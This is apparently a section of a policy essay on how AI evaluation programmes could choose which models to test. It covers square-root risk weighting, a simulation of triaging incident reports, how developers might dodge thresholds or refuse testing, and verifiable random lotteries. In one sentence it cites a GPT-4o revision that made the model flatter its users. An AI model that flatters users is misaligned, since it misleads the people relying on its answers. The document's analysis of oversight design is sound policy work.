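| How guards choose | Checks on each high-risk person for every check on another person | Average checks to find the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 100 | 1,000 |
| By the square root of risk | 10 | 597 |
| In order of risk, each person once | 1 | 254 |

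The last row requires guards who keep records, as AI evaluators do. Evaluators don't need the square root for the first evaluation of each system, since they can work down the list.

The result fits retesting better. A clean test stops being valid when the developer updates the model or connects it to new tools, so testing the system again is no longer a waste. Tests can also miss a danger. Press finds that the square-root rule comes closer to the best possible search as guards get less reliable at recognising wrongdoers, because even guards who keep perfect records of whom they have checked then have to check people again. The best rule also gives more checks to people whose wrongdoing the guards are more likely to miss. If a test catches a certain kind of dangerous system only a quarter as often as others, that kind should get twice as many checks.

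Other assumptions fit AI systems badly. There may be several dangerous systems or none, some would do far more damage than others, and nobody knows accurately how likely each one is to be dangerous. Using the square root reduces the effect of errors in these probabilities, since a risk estimate that is 100 times too high leads to only ten times too many checks. In *Racial profiling to limit terror attacks is fundamentally flawed* (2010), Press went further and recommended choosing everyone equally often, partly because that is robust against false assumptions and easy to carry out.

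For AI, setting how often each model is tested by the square root of its estimated risk seems a reasonable compromise. If a programme thinks its riskiest model is 100 times as likely as an old chatbot to become dangerous, it might retest that model 10 times as often, with tests every three months for the model and every 30 months for the chatbot.

### How priorities change what people report

Once systems are on the market, a programme's ranking depends partly on reports from users and researchers, who may stop reporting if nobody acts on their reports. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates an authority that receives more reports than it can handle. The simulation covers which reports the authority handles but not which models it tests, though the two choices affect each other.

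The simulated authority receives an average of 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing events and 5 from experts. It can do about half the work they require. Each report has a cost, a potential damage and an "accessibility", which is how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. Priority rises with accessibility multiplied by damage, on a logarithmic scale so that a few extreme reports don't dominate. The researchers simulated each of four policies 100 times over 15 months, using the first three months to set the authority's capacity. The last column below is the average damage divided by the average cost.

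| Policy | Average potential damage of handled reports | Average cost | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random order | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| High priority, but spread across types of risk | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Working in priority order is about twice as good as working in random order after accounting for cost, down from almost three times as good before. Spreading the work across types of risk makes the result only slightly worse by this measure.

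Part of this advantage comes from Cebrian and colleagues' assumption that expert reports typically describe much more serious problems than user reports. A policy that prioritises potential damage was therefore bound to favour experts. They also tried the policies on about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, and serious cases again came first. But they estimated potential damage with an automatic toxicity score, on which a polite answer with a dangerous medical error scores much lower than a stream of insults.

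In a second part of the simulation, each group becomes more willing to report if the authority handles more of its reports than the group expected, and less willing if the authority handles fewer. As a hypothetical example, a group whose willingness drops by 3% a month would go from 25 reports a month to about 17 after a year. In the simulation, experts reported more over time and the public reported less. Security and alignment problems declined because the authority worked on them, while poor user experience and weak content moderation came back.

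In the simulation, experts never report privacy problems, misinformation or bias, so an authority that loses its public reporters receives fewer reports of all three. Real experts do report such problems, so the model overstates this loss. The feedback loop is still plausible. If users of a companion app complain for a year and no evaluator looks at it, many will stop complaining, and the programme may then rank the app even lower because it receives fewer complaints. Handling a few randomly chosen low-priority reports each month would weaken this loop.

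### How developers can avoid selection

A developer can change its product, paperwork or level of cooperation in response to a selection rule, whereas tourists couldn't change their infection rate in response to Eva.

The simplest way to avoid evaluation is to stay just under a threshold. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it by 10%, to 9.9 × 10^24, and fall below the EU's presumption of systemic risk with a model that is hardly any weaker. A company near a limit of 45 million users could split its assistant into two apps to keep each one under the limit.

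Each of these choices can have an innocent explanation, so avoidance is hard to prove in a single case and easier to see across many models. If 12 models fall just below a threshold and two just above it, developers are probably trying to stay below it. Random checks below the threshold make this less attractive, because any model there could still be evaluated.

A developer can also avoid evaluation by calling a new model an update. The line between the two is vague, and even an honest label can keep a harmful change away from evaluators. OpenAI's revision that made GPT-4o flatter its users, for example, was an update by any normal definition. A programme can reduce the problem by entering every version in the lottery, including those that appear only in release notes. It could also treat a version as new when the developer's own test scores change by more than an agreed amount.

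Refusals are harder to deal with, because choosing systems at random gives a programme no extra power to make developers cooperate. Say it draws ten systems and three developers refuse. If it finds no serious problem in the other seven, up to 35% of the systems whose developers cooperate could still have one, and the programme has learned nothing about systems whose developers would refuse. Developers with something to hide are presumably more likely to refuse, so replacing the three with more willing companies would make systems look safer than they are. The programme should report the refusals alongside the results.

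The programme could also ask developers for consent earlier. A testing agreement might let it pick one in ten of a developer's minor releases at random for a light test. The developer would then agree before knowing which releases would be tested, and refusing later would break a promise. If a developer still refuses, evaluators can buy an ordinary subscription on release day and test the product as customers, though by then it already has users.

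### Published, secret and partly random rules

A programme can publish its selection rule, keep it secret, or publish it and add a lottery.

| | Published rule | Secret rule | Published rule with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Strong above the line, almost none below | Some everywhere, until developers work out where the line is | Strong above the line, some below |
| Predictability | Developers can plan for a test | Developers may be caught unprepared | Developers can plan for the main rule and know the odds of the rest |
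| Accountability | Outsiders can check each choice | Outsiders have to trust the officials | Outsiders can check the choices and the draw |

The best argument for a classified threshold like the American one is that secrecy makes it harder for developers to keep a model just below it. But this protection weakens over time. A developer that submits six models and learns which three the officials selected already has a fair idea of the threshold, and a large company with many releases will learn it sooner than a start-up.

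A published rule can be as opaque as a secret one if nobody can understand it. The workplace study's researchers acknowledge in The Regulatory Review that many machine-learning methods are "black boxes", which raises concerns about transparency and fairness. Eva's designers chose a method that gave each type of traveller a single score, partly so they could explain to Greek officials why some tests went to groups that didn't look especially risky. An AI programme will have to give the same explanation when a company with a harmless product asks why it must spend two weeks helping evaluators.

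How much random testing deters developers depends on the odds of being tested and the consequences of a bad result. If each minor release has a 5% chance of being tested, a developer with ten such releases a year has a 40% chance of being tested at least once. That may be enough to make the developer run the tests itself beforehand, provided the programme publishes its findings. If a bad result stays private and has no consequences, even a 50% chance of a test won't change the developer's behaviour much.

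The draw has to be verifiably random, or companies will say that officials picked them on purpose. A programme could number the systems on its list, deposit the list with an auditor, and then use the winning numbers of a national lottery to choose among them. The auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed the list after the draw. The draw would need to happen when a developer first gives notice of a release, to leave time for a light test.
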